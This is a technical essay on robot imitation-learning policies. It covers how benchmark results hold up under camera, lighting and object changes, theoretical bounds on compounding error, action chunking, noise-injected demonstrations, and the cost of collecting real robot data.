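RADAR uses only the opening image and the instruction, so it cannot detect a heavier jug or a slippery table. Its labels also don't measure difficulty, since raising the table by one centimetre and raising it by thirty could both count as behavioural. RADAR also needs access to the training data, which companies often keep private. Many benchmarks avoid that problem by fine-tuning every model on the same small set of demonstrations and then changing the tests in known ways.

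### Cameras, starting positions and lighting

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes seven kinds of change, one at a time, to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for one arm. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 test variants. The paper tests ten models, eight of which had success rates above 85% on the original tasks. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same kinds of change to simulated two-arm tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results on both benchmarks for π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence.

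The table shows the loss in success rate, in percentage points:

| Change | Ten models, average, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 22 | 33 |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 19 | 51 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 7 | 14 |
| Object layout | 30 | 11 | 22 |
| Lighting | 30 | 0 | 29 |
| Instruction wording | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| Background | 23 | 2 | 7 |

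The changes in the rows are not equally severe. Fei and colleagues describe them as modest, but they moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, and there is no common unit for comparing that with replacing a painted wall with a brick one. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much they changed each factor.

Still, camera position is a weakness on both benchmarks. The camera stayed in one place in the original demonstrations, so a policy could learn a fixed relation between positions in the image and movements of the arm. Fine-tuning one model on more than 20,000 varied simulated recordings raised its success under camera changes from 56% to 93%, but raised its success from unusual starting poses only from 22% to 30%.

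A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand, so its view of the object stays much the same. When the outside camera changed, a version of the OpenVLA-OFT model with a wrist camera succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 17% for a version without one. But policies can come to depend on the wrist camera. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) found in *MolmoSpaces* that covering the wrist camera reduced π0.5's success rate at picking up objects to 2%, while covering the outside camera reduced it to 20%.

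Kim and colleagues' benchmark contains more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. The π models they tested had learned mainly from real robots and were not fine-tuned on these scenes, so the rooms, the objects and the simulator's images were all new to them. π0.5 did worse when the arm started away from its usual pose, but brighter or dimmer light had little effect. Kim and colleagues think the lighting mattered little because training had included artificially altered images.

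The effect of lighting varies most between benchmarks. π0.5 lost nothing on LIBERO-Plus but 29 points on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. The other five policies lost only 1 to 3 points there, so π0.5's drop may come from how it was fine-tuned for that benchmark rather than from lighting in general. The kind of lighting change may matter too. MolmoSpaces varied only brightness, but in the real-robot trials in *ΔWAM*, π0.5's average progress at moving ingredients fell from 0.73 in ordinary light to 0.10 in green light, with only three trials in each condition.

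Results can also differ when the model and the benchmark are the same. Fei and colleagues reported 14% success under camera changes for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, while a rerun listed in *ΔWAM* reached 61%. Other results agree more closely. *RoboSeed* (2026) found that a version of the ABot-M0 model had 96.8% success on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.6% and 80.5% in the *ΔWAM* table.

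Newer policies have fixed some of these weaknesses, but not all the same ones. Two examples from 2026 are world action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. The model in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 96% of LIBERO-Plus tests with unusual starting poses but only 61% of those with camera changes. CSWAM, from the appliance maker Midea, showed the opposite pattern, with 52% on starting poses and 86% on camera changes. None of these benchmark results include π0.7, so they may understate what the latest models can handle.

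Several changes at once reduce a policy's success more than tests of each change alone suggest. Suppose a new camera position leaves 60% of a policy's usual successes and blur leaves 80%. If the two effects were independent, 48% would remain with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found fewer successes than independence would predict. A new kitchen usually changes the light, the background and the layout together, so multiplying the results of one-factor tests will probably overestimate how often the policy succeeds there.

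### New objects and instructions

A policy can also fail by competently performing a task it wasn't asked to do. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, designed simulated scenes with several objects and destinations that an instruction could refer to, so a policy cannot infer the task from the image alone. They fine-tuned seven models on about 7,000 demonstrations per robot, then tested them with new positions, new object instances, new combinations of familiar steps, and new object categories. They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that moved the arms through software commands, without fine-tuning it on these tasks.

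| What was new, besides the clutter | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1 Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.8% | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Positions | 68.6% | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| Object instances | 55.4% | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| Combinations of steps | 46.7% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Object categories | 26.4% | 18.6% | 52.4% |

The rows contain different tasks, so the difference between two rows does not measure the effect of the change. New positions appear to help π0.5 only because the tasks in that row are easier. On tasks tested both with and without the change, success generally fell. New positions hurt π0 badly and π0.5 much less, while new object instances hurt the models more evenly. On two-armed robots, policies could often pick up an object with the arm not used for that task in training, but they struggled to open or close things with the untrained arm, which requires precise contact.

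Five of the seven fine-tuned models, including π0.5, had their lowest success rates with new categories. To find out why, Wilcox and colleagues counted how often a robot completed a different task from the one in the instruction. If $S$ is the success rate and $D$ the rate of completing a wrong task, the language following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}.$$

For π0.5 with one arm, $L$ was 88% in the familiar tasks and 44% with new categories. Given its success rates, this implies that it completed a wrong task in about 9% of familiar attempts and about a third of attempts with new categories. In those attempts, it carried out a movement successfully but with the wrong object.

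GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite problem. Its success rate was no lower with unfamiliar categories, but it was only 13% on tasks such as opening drawers and 27% on passing objects between hands. So general-purpose models contain the knowledge of what a gravy boat looks like, and fine-tuning a policy on a few dozen tasks may weaken its access to that knowledge. Consistent with this explanation, GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model whose vision-language part stayed fixed during training, did better than π0.5 on new categories with two arms (26% against 19%), although it did much worse on familiar tasks. Adding demonstrations of 736 more tasks, which used the same verbs with different objects, did not significantly improve π0.5.

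The benchmarks seem to conflict on how much wording matters. Rewritten instructions did relatively little harm on LIBERO-Plus, but Fei and colleagues showed that OpenVLA-OFT was barely using the instructions. When they gave it a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. It had learned which movement goes with which scene.

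In MolmoSpaces, where scenes contain many objects, π0's success at picking up objects depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. Its success rate was within 1 percentage point of π0.5's when the verbs were common in π0's training data, but 14 points lower when they were rarer. Kim and colleagues, who tested this only for picking up objects, conclude that π0's main weakness on this task was in processing the instruction rather than in moving the arm. A test of wording is informative only if the robot needs the instruction to do the task, and in LIBERO it often does not.

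### Where long tasks fail

Overall success rates do not show how far the robot got through a task. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked progress through four long tasks in simulated kitchens: filling a pan to soak, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. They ran each attempt under normal conditions, then repeated it with the same starting state, instruction and random seed, changing only the lighting, the outside camera's angle, the position of the robot's base or the sharpness of the images. All 1,040 runs used Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

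Under normal conditions, the model succeeded in 74% of attempts. Cutting the light to 40% of its usual intensity reduced the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Shifting the base by a random amount, typically around 10 cm, and turning it by around 10 degrees reduced it by 26 points. Blur reduced it the most, to 55%, then 22.5%, then 0% as the blur increased.

Blur also made the robot fail earlier. Mild blur and a camera rotation of up to 6 degrees each lowered the success rate by 19 points. Of the attempts that changed from success to failure, 36% ended before the robot had completed the first stage under mild blur, compared with 19% under rotation. Under the heaviest blur, all such attempts ended before that point. Failing early is often safer, since a robot that never reaches the tap can't leave it running.

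The paired runs also show that individual outcomes can change while the average stays the same. Rotating the camera by up to 2 degrees did not change the success rate, but four of the 80 attempts went from success to failure and another four went from failure to success. Wang and colleagues had confirmed that the same seed reproduced the same actions, so random variation in the policy does not explain the differences. Many attempts seem to be close enough to failure that a tiny change decides the outcome.

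The study's scope is narrow because few tasks were suitable. GR00T N1.5 reached the required 12 successes out of 20 in only 4 of the 16 candidate tasks. Two other models succeeded in 1 and 2 of 40 ordinary attempts, so their success rates had almost no room to fall.

### Why familiar tests do not predict robustness

UniVLA scored 95.2% on the original LIBERO tasks and 42.9% overall on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions. π0.5 scored 96.9% and 85.7%, and another model, FastWAM, scored 97.6% and 51.5%. FastWAM did best of the three on the original tasks but far worse than π0.5 under the changed conditions.

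The training objective gives the same score to policies that choose the same actions at every recorded moment. One policy may locate the plate in the image, while another reaches for the spot where the plate always was during training. Both score high on a test with the plate in its usual place. Fei and colleagues found signs of the second behavior: adding distracting objects barely lowered several models' performance, but moving the target lowered it a lot. Differences between models are also hard to see when scores are near 100%.

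A test with varied scenes can also overstate how well a policy handles new scenes if training included the same kind of variation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CSWAM*, compared two ways of training FastWAM for RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Trained on 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes and 2,500 in clean ones, FastWAM succeeded in 91.8% of attempts in randomised scenes. Trained on only the 2,500 clean demonstrations, it succeeded in 10.2%. Some of that difference comes from having less data, but the second version still succeeded in 76.7% of attempts in clean scenes, so the first version's high score depended on seeing similar randomised scenes in training. CSWAM, which adds a history of earlier frames and a visual encoder that is less sensitive to appearance, reached 45.2% in randomised scenes after training only on clean ones.

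Liu and colleagues then tested both models on a real two-armed robot, with 20 attempts per task and condition:

| What had changed | FastWAM, sorting toys | CSWAM, sorting toys | FastWAM, folding a towel | CSWAM, folding a towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 65% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Room, lighting and tabletop | 25% | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| All of these, plus objects and containers | 10% | 75% | 0% | 10% |

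When only the room was new, CSWAM succeeded in all 40 attempts. The same model folded the towel in 2 of 20 attempts when the lighting, tabletop, towel and container were also new. A demonstration in one new room would have been a poor guide to its reliability in another.

### Agreement between simulated and real tests

Apart from a few real trials, these results come from simulators, which only approximate real images and contact physics, so a common objection is that the results may not match how policies perform on real hardware. For two of the benchmarks, the results were checked against those from RoboArena, where people at different sites run policies on real robots and compare them without knowing which policy is which.

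Kim and colleagues compared success at picking up objects in MolmoSpaces with results from 752 real picking trials in RoboArena. The correlation was 0.96, and the rank correlation was 0.98. For opening and closing things, the correlation was also positive but much less certain. These correlations come from very few policies, because the manipulation tests cover only three π models and a family of single-task policies called CAP.

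Wilcox and colleagues compared five types of model. Their two-armed benchmark ranked all five in the same order as RoboArena, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The single-armed benchmark covered four of them and swapped the last two. But several of the real-world scores are close. π0.5 leads the next model by 30 points on RoboArena's rating scale, or about a 54% win rate under the usual Elo formula.

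The match is also less direct than it looks, because RoboArena tested versions trained on real data, while MESA tested the same designs after fine-tuning on simulated data. When Wilcox and colleagues ran the versions trained on real data in their simulator without fine-tuning, success rates were too low to rank them reliably.

Both checks compare overall performance, so they support using simulators to decide which of two policies is better. They don't test whether a 10-degree camera rotation lowers performance by the same number of points on a real robot as in a simulated kitchen. Measuring that would require matched real trials for each kind of change, with hundreds of attempts per condition. Tests across many real homes, such as the 30-home test of the Helix 2.5 model in a later section, address the owner's question more directly. But homes differ in so many ways that these tests rarely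 show which change caused a failure.

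## How a robot's own errors take it off its training data

A robot would encounter distribution shift even in the kitchen where its demonstrations took place, because its actions help determine which states come next and a learned policy never matches the demonstrator perfectly. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far along a plate's rim, the plate tilts as it rises. The next camera image shows a tilted plate, which may not appear in any demonstration, so the policy is more likely to make another error.

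Theorists disagree about how much harm this compounding error does. In some results, the error does not depend on the length of the task, while in others it grows exponentially with length. The results rest on different assumptions, and those that matter most for a robot arm concern what happens after a small mistake.

### ALVINN

In the late 1980s, a small neural network called ALVINN steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University using camera images. The first version learned from 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN* that to train on real roads, the network would need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

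A later version learned from a person driving the van. A careful driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no images from near the edge and no examples of steering back from it. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau solved this with artificial examples. Software shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the driver's steering direction to match. With the original, this gave 15 examples per image. After about five minutes of training, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

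Pomerleau described drift as a risk to prevent, but later papers, including *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), describe it as something that happened when his van steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

Shifting the image worked because simple geometry gives both the view from half a metre to the left and the steering that corrects the offset. Nobody has an equally simple formula for how a table looks after the gripper has knocked over a glass, or for what the arm should do next.

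### The T²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage drift can do, and Ross and colleagues restate the result. Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps under policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps. A test on held-out demonstrations measures this average error rate.

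Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, the robot does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the robot may be in states that no demonstration contains, and the training error gives no information about them. In the worst case, every one of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps costs 1. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding up over all steps gives

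$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10 lost steps. If each mistake caused one lost step and had no further effect, the expected loss would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1 steps.

The policy reaches the full 10 only if all its mistakes fall on the first step, when it has a 10% chance of losing the whole attempt. The table adds two cases in between, both with the same risk of a mistake at every step. The robot never recovers in the first case and has a 20% chance of recovering at each step in the second. The right-hand column uses 400 decisions, the upper end of the range for two minutes of table clearing.

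| Expected steps lost, with ε = 0.001 | T = 100 | T = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do not spread | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% chance of recovery per step | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| No recovery | 4.9 | 70.5 |
| T²ε bound | 10 | 160 |

Making the task four times as long multiplies the loss by about four if the robot can recover from its errors and by about 14 if it cannot. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that a policy does lose this much on some problems.

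### Recoverability

Some mistakes are easy to correct. If the robot grips a plate badly, a competent operator could take over, put the plate down and grip it again, which would take perhaps five decisions. But no later action helps if the robot pushes a glass off the table.

Recoverability measures this difference. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

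$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the policy's error rate in the states that the robot itself visits. Their proof compares a series of mixed attempts. In the first, the expert makes every decision. In the next, the policy makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest, and so on until the policy makes all of them. Two neighbouring attempts in the series differ in one decision, which changes the cost by at most $u$ if the policy and the expert disagree there, and not at all if they agree. Adding up the $T$ differences gives the bound.

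With $u = 5$, $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.5. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt, $u$ is about $T$, and the bound is 10 again.

However, a small $u$ doesn't make behaviour cloning safe, because the bound uses $\varepsilon'$ and behaviour cloning minimises only $\varepsilon$. The expert may know how to regrip a plate, but if they never had to while recording, the policy has no examples to learn from. The DAgger algorithm, covered in a later section, deals with this by having the expert label states that the robot has reached.

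### When the horizon does not matter

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound applies to a given error rate, so a company planning its data collection can't use it alone to work out how many more demonstrations a long task needs than a short one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the longer task can require no extra demonstrations if training uses the logarithmic loss that is standard in behaviour cloning.

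The idea is easiest to see when training selects from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. Call a policy bad if it would disagree with the expert at least once in more than a fraction $\delta$ of attempts. The probability that $n$ demonstrations all fail to expose a particular bad policy is at most $(1-\delta)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\delta n}$. The probability that any bad policy survives is then at most $|\Pi|e^{-\delta n}$, and this becomes small once $\delta$ is somewhat larger than $\log|\Pi|/n$. A policy that agrees with the expert throughout an attempt earns the same reward. If the total reward for an attempt is at most $R$, the expected loss of reward is therefore roughly

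$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of attempts. This bound does not depend on the horizon, so it is the same whether an attempt has 100 decisions or 10,000.

This is compatible with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound because a longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per decision can fall as $T$ grows. If a policy makes one isolated mistake in 1% of attempts, then $\varepsilon = 0.01/T$ and $T^2\varepsilon = 0.01T$, which is 1% of the worst possible cost for any horizon.

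Foster and colleagues' result needs several assumptions:

- The total reward must have a fixed limit, as it does when a task simply succeeds or fails. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$.
- The same policy must serve every step. If training has to learn a separate policy for each step, another factor of $T$ appears.
- The set of policies must include the expert's.
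- The expert must always choose the same action in the same state. For an expert who varies, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with $T^2$ when every step carries reward, although a condition similar to recoverability brings it back to linear growth.

People who teleoperate robots certainly vary, so the last assumption is doubtful for most robot datasets.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, using trained policies as experts. They varied the task length and scaled the reward so that its total did not depend on the length. The gap between learner and expert did not grow with task length in either case, and it shrank slightly in BeamRider.

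### Continuous actions and incremental stability

All these results count the decisions on which the policy and the expert disagree. That count is useless for a robot arm, because joint angles are continuous and the policy will almost never output exactly the expert's number. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give the example of a learner given $n$ exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1. It can learn the function to within about $1/n$, but the probability that its answer at a new point is exactly right can still be zero. Then $\varepsilon$ would be 1, and the earlier bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ would be $T^2$, which is more than the robot could possibly lose. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can itself compound.

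With continuous actions, the policy is always slightly wrong, and what matters is whether small deviations shrink or grow. Control theorists describe this with incremental stability. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a strong version of it. Take two attempts, one with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the other with states $s_t'$ and actions $a_t'$. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair and every $t$,

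$$\|s_t - s_t'\| \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}\,\|s_1 - s_1'\| \;+\; C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\,\|a_k - a_k'\|.$$

In words, the effects of a different starting state and of each different action fade at a fixed rate. Suppose $C = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$. If someone bumps the arm by 1 cm and the commands stay the same, the arm is at most about 2 mm off course ten steps later. If every command is wrong by 1 mm, the arm is never off by more than $C/(1-\rho) = 10$ times that, or 1 cm, however long the task lasts.

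A system is open-loop stable if it has this property when it plays back a fixed list of commands, and closed-loop stable if it has the property when a policy keeps correcting it. A walking robot that plays back fixed motor commands usually falls over, so at best it is closed-loop stable. Many robot arms have a built-in controller that drives the hand to whatever position the policy specifies. Zhang and colleagues argue that this controller makes the arm open-loop stable for a policy that commands positions.

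The argument is convincing for the arm but less so for the objects it touches. A plate that has slid two centimetres stays where it is, so the difference between the two attempts does not fade, and the formula does not hold for the plate's position.

### Exponential growth

Compounding error is limited if the learned policy keeps the robot stable in closed loop. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the robot's extra cost is then at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on $T$. But demonstrations only show that the expert keeps the robot stable, and a policy with nearly the same actions may not.

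They prove this by constructing two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Both are stable with and without the expert. The state has two parts, which we can call forward position and sideways drift, and the demonstrations contain no information about how the expert corrects drift. Let $a$ be the strength of the robot's reaction to drift. For one setting of the construction, a robot that copies the recorded actions multiplies its drift at every step by

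$$1.4 + a \ \text{ in the first system}, \qquad -0.9 + a \ \text{ in the second}.$$

The expert uses $a = -1.4$ in the first system and $a = 0.9$ in the second, which removes drift in a single step in each case. The learner has to choose $a$ without knowing which system it is in. If it chooses $-1.4$ and is in the second system, the drift more than doubles at every step. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which makes the drift grow by 15% per step in both systems. Sending no commands would be safe, but the robot would not be imitating the expert. The drift starts with a small, unavoidable error early in the attempt.

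The full theorem adds curved dynamics and a harder learning problem. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the error on the expert's states that a learner can achieve with $n$ demonstrations, then for some system in the family the robot's extra cost is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how abruptly the policy's average action can change between nearby states. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for $T = 100$ and 300 million for $T = 400$, so over a long task the error simply reaches the cap.

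The theorem covers policies that change smoothly with the state, use only the current state, and are either deterministic or add the same randomness in every state. It holds for every training method that uses demonstrations alone, so a better loss function does not help. If the system may be unstable without the expert's corrections and the state has enough dimensions, the factor becomes $2^T$ for every type of policy. At that rate, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about ten centimetres in ten steps.

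The contrast with Foster and colleagues comes down to assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions | How the loss can grow with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell's bound | A fixed rate of mismatched actions in the expert's states | In proportion to T² |
| Foster and colleagues | The policy can match actions exactly; one policy for all steps; consistent expert; fixed total reward | Not at all |
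| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; smooth policy without memory | Exponentially, up to a cap |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, possibly unstable system | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; any policy | Exponentially, up to a cap |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, spread-out data | Continuous actions; smooth policy; the expert keeps the system stable; demonstrations vary in every direction | At most in proportion to T, for a given training error |

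The assumptions of Simchowitz and colleagues fit robot arms better, since commands are continuous and nobody knows the exact dynamics of a cluttered table. But their exponential results are for the worst case. They prove that errors can grow exponentially in some systems, but not how common those systems are. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its losses did not grow with the horizon.

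Simchowitz and colleagues tested standard methods on their difficult stable system. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in use rose. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable if left alone. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise as π0.7's action expert does, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. Executing several actions at a time improved them further.

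### Executing actions in chunks

π0.7 already executes several actions between predictions, a technique called action chunking. Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking can stop errors from compounding, although engineers adopted it for other reasons, such as giving a slow model time to compute.

The danger in the two-system example came from the robot's reaction to its own drift. If the policy reacts wrongly at every step, it can amplify a deviation faster than the system's natural stability reduces it. While the robot executes a chunk of actions, the policy doesn't react, so the deviation has time to shrink. As a simplified example, suppose each new prediction triples a deviation, which then shrinks by 20% per step. A robot that predicts at every step multiplies the deviation by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 per step. A robot that executes eight actions per prediction multiplies it by 3 × 0.8⁸,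 or about 0.5, per chunk.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds the total squared deviation from the expert's path by a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, with no dependence on $T$. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, so short chunks can be enough. The theorem's two main conditions are that the system is open-loop stable and that the policy is stable in the world implied by its predicted action sequences, which can differ from the real one. Zhang and colleagues assume the second condition and suggest looking for training methods that enforce it.

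One test of the theory used a difficult simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool. The models learned from 100 demonstrations by a trained policy and received the full state, so hidden information could not explain the results. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting longer sequences had much less effect when the robot still executed one action at a time. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable, chunking made performance much worse.

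Chunking slows the robot's reactions. π0.7 executes each chunk for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds without using new camera images. If the child reaches for a glass during that time, the arm continues its planned motion. Chunking also does not help once a plate has slid, because the plate will not return to its place on its own.

### Adding noise to demonstrations

When the system is not open-loop stable, the $2^T$ result rules out any solution that changes only the policy or the training method, so the demonstrations have to change. One way is to disturb the robot while the expert is controlling it, so that the recordings include the expert's recoveries. ALVINN did something similar in software by shifting images.

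Laskey and colleagues developed a method called DART that matches the disturbances to the robot's own mistakes. The supervisor first records some demonstrations, and the team trains a policy on them. They then measure how the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's, using

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

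This matrix records how large the errors are in each direction and which errors tend to occur together. The team then adds random noise with the same pattern to the next demonstrations, scaled up to the error they expect from the finished robot.

In one test, four people taught a real Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Each person recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The robot cleared a path to the bottle in 79% of attempts with DART and in 49% with ordinary behaviour cloning. DART's success rate fell to 72% with twice as much noise, and Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger disturbances may have been too much for the human supervisors.

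On four simulated walking and running robots, DART performed as well as DAgger. During data collection on the simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5%, while DAgger ran policies whose reward was 80% below the supervisor's. Running such poor policies on a physical robot could cause many more falls.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler method. They record some demonstrations normally, and in the others they add random noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, to the expert's actions. The robot executes the noisy action, but the dataset stores the action the expert intended. The normal demonstrations are still needed because noise pushes the robot off the expert's usual path, and a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can end up with a lasting error that more data does not remove.

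When half of the demonstrations are noisy, the bound on the squared deviation is proportional to $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared training error, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The bound now grows linearly with $T$ instead of exponentially. More noise tightens it, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is.

Adding equal noise in all directions works because the noise and the robot's mistakes both act through the motors. If the system amplifies deviations in some direction, it amplifies the noise in that direction too, so the demonstrations contain the most corrections where mistakes would grow fastest. In directions where the noise barely moves the robot, its mistakes will barely move it either.

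On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger and DART without running the learned policy during data collection. Storing the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. Once there were enough noisy demonstrations, the exact proportion of normal ones mattered little.

Laskey and colleagues, by contrast, found that noise of equal size in all directions performed badly in their simulations. The strength of the noise may explain part of the disagreement. Laskey's team used a standard deviation of 1 for every motor command, while Zhang and colleagues describe disturbances of about 0.4 per command, on a scale from −1 to 1, as sizable.

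The theory requires smooth dynamics, but the dynamics are not smooth when a robot makes contact with objects. It also requires an expert who can recover from every disturbance, which is hard for a person teleoperating two arms with a full glass in one hand. Zhang and colleagues used trained policies as experts in their tests, and they warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Motor noise also prepares a robot only for the consequences of its own errors, not for changes in its surroundings such as dark plates or a higher table.

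### When more varied states do not help

Noise helps by widening the range of states in the data, but *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* reports experiments in which aiming for as much variety as possible fails. The experiments used two simulated tasks, moving a point around an obstacle and putting a square nut on a peg, with hand-written programs supplying the demonstrations.

The experiments compared two sources of variety, which can produce the same range of states. System noise disturbs the robot's movement after the demonstrator has chosen an action, so the recorded action is still right for the state. Policy noise changes the demonstrator's action, so the recorded action is wrong. With many demonstrations, policy noise was only moderately worse than system noise, because the errors averaged out. With few, it was much worse, because a policy cannot recover the intended action from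 a handful of noisy examples. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding about storing the intended actions.

Even system noise helped only up to a point on the nut task, because variety spreads a fixed number of recordings more thinly. The paper includes a formula for the probability that the robot's next state is close to one in the data:

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)^{d}\right)^{N},$$

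where $N$ is the number of recordings from the same starting state, $d$ the number of dimensions, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $r$ the distance that counts as close in each dimension. The error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. With ten dimensions, ten recordings and $r = 2\sigma$, the probability is 86%. Doubling the noise reduces it to 1.5%, and even 1,000 recordings bring it back only to 77%.

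Human demonstrations show a similar pattern. For the nut task, the paper compares one dataset from a proficient operator with three from groups of differing skill. By its measure, the proficient operator's and the least skilled group's datasets had the most varied states, but policies trained on them succeeded in 58% and 2% of attempts, respectively. The proficient dataset was twice as large, which explains some of the gap. The least skilled group also gripped different parts of the nut, so similar states came with conflicting actions. Their demonstrations were more than twice as long, at 350 steps against 150, which gave the policy more opportunities to drift.

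The paper recommends that demonstrators act as consistently as possible in any given state and that variety come from other sources, such as different starting positions and physical disturbances. For table clearing, the company could start its recordings with the plates in many different places but ask all its operators to grip them the same way.

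## What real-world robot data costs and what more of it buys

More varied demonstrations would help with most of the problems covered so far, but people have to record them in the physical world, one attempt at a time, which kept robot datasets small for years. Some companies have since moved most of the recording from robots to people with handheld or wearable devices, and the largest datasets have grown from about 3,000 hours to more than 500,000. Robots trained on more of this data succeed more often. It is less clear how much each extra hour helps, because many published curves plot how well a model predicts recorded actions rather than how often a robot finishes the job.

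### One hour of data per hour of work

Developers of language models could start from text that people had already written. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of usable text, and notes that no equivalent stock of good public robot data exists. Thousands of factory robots work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). Most of that data would show the same weld repeatedly.

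A company that wants data on clearing tables therefore has to make it. With teleoperation, one robot and one operator produce at most an hour of recordings per hour, and usually much less. After every attempt, somebody has to take the dishes out of the tub and lay the table again. Robots also wear out, break down and need safety checks. When Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected teleoperated demonstrations for the company Simple AI in *HiFi-UMI*, each session needed an assistant as well as an operator, to reset the scene, watch for danger and restart the robot after a fault. Potter adds, with less certainty, that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training.

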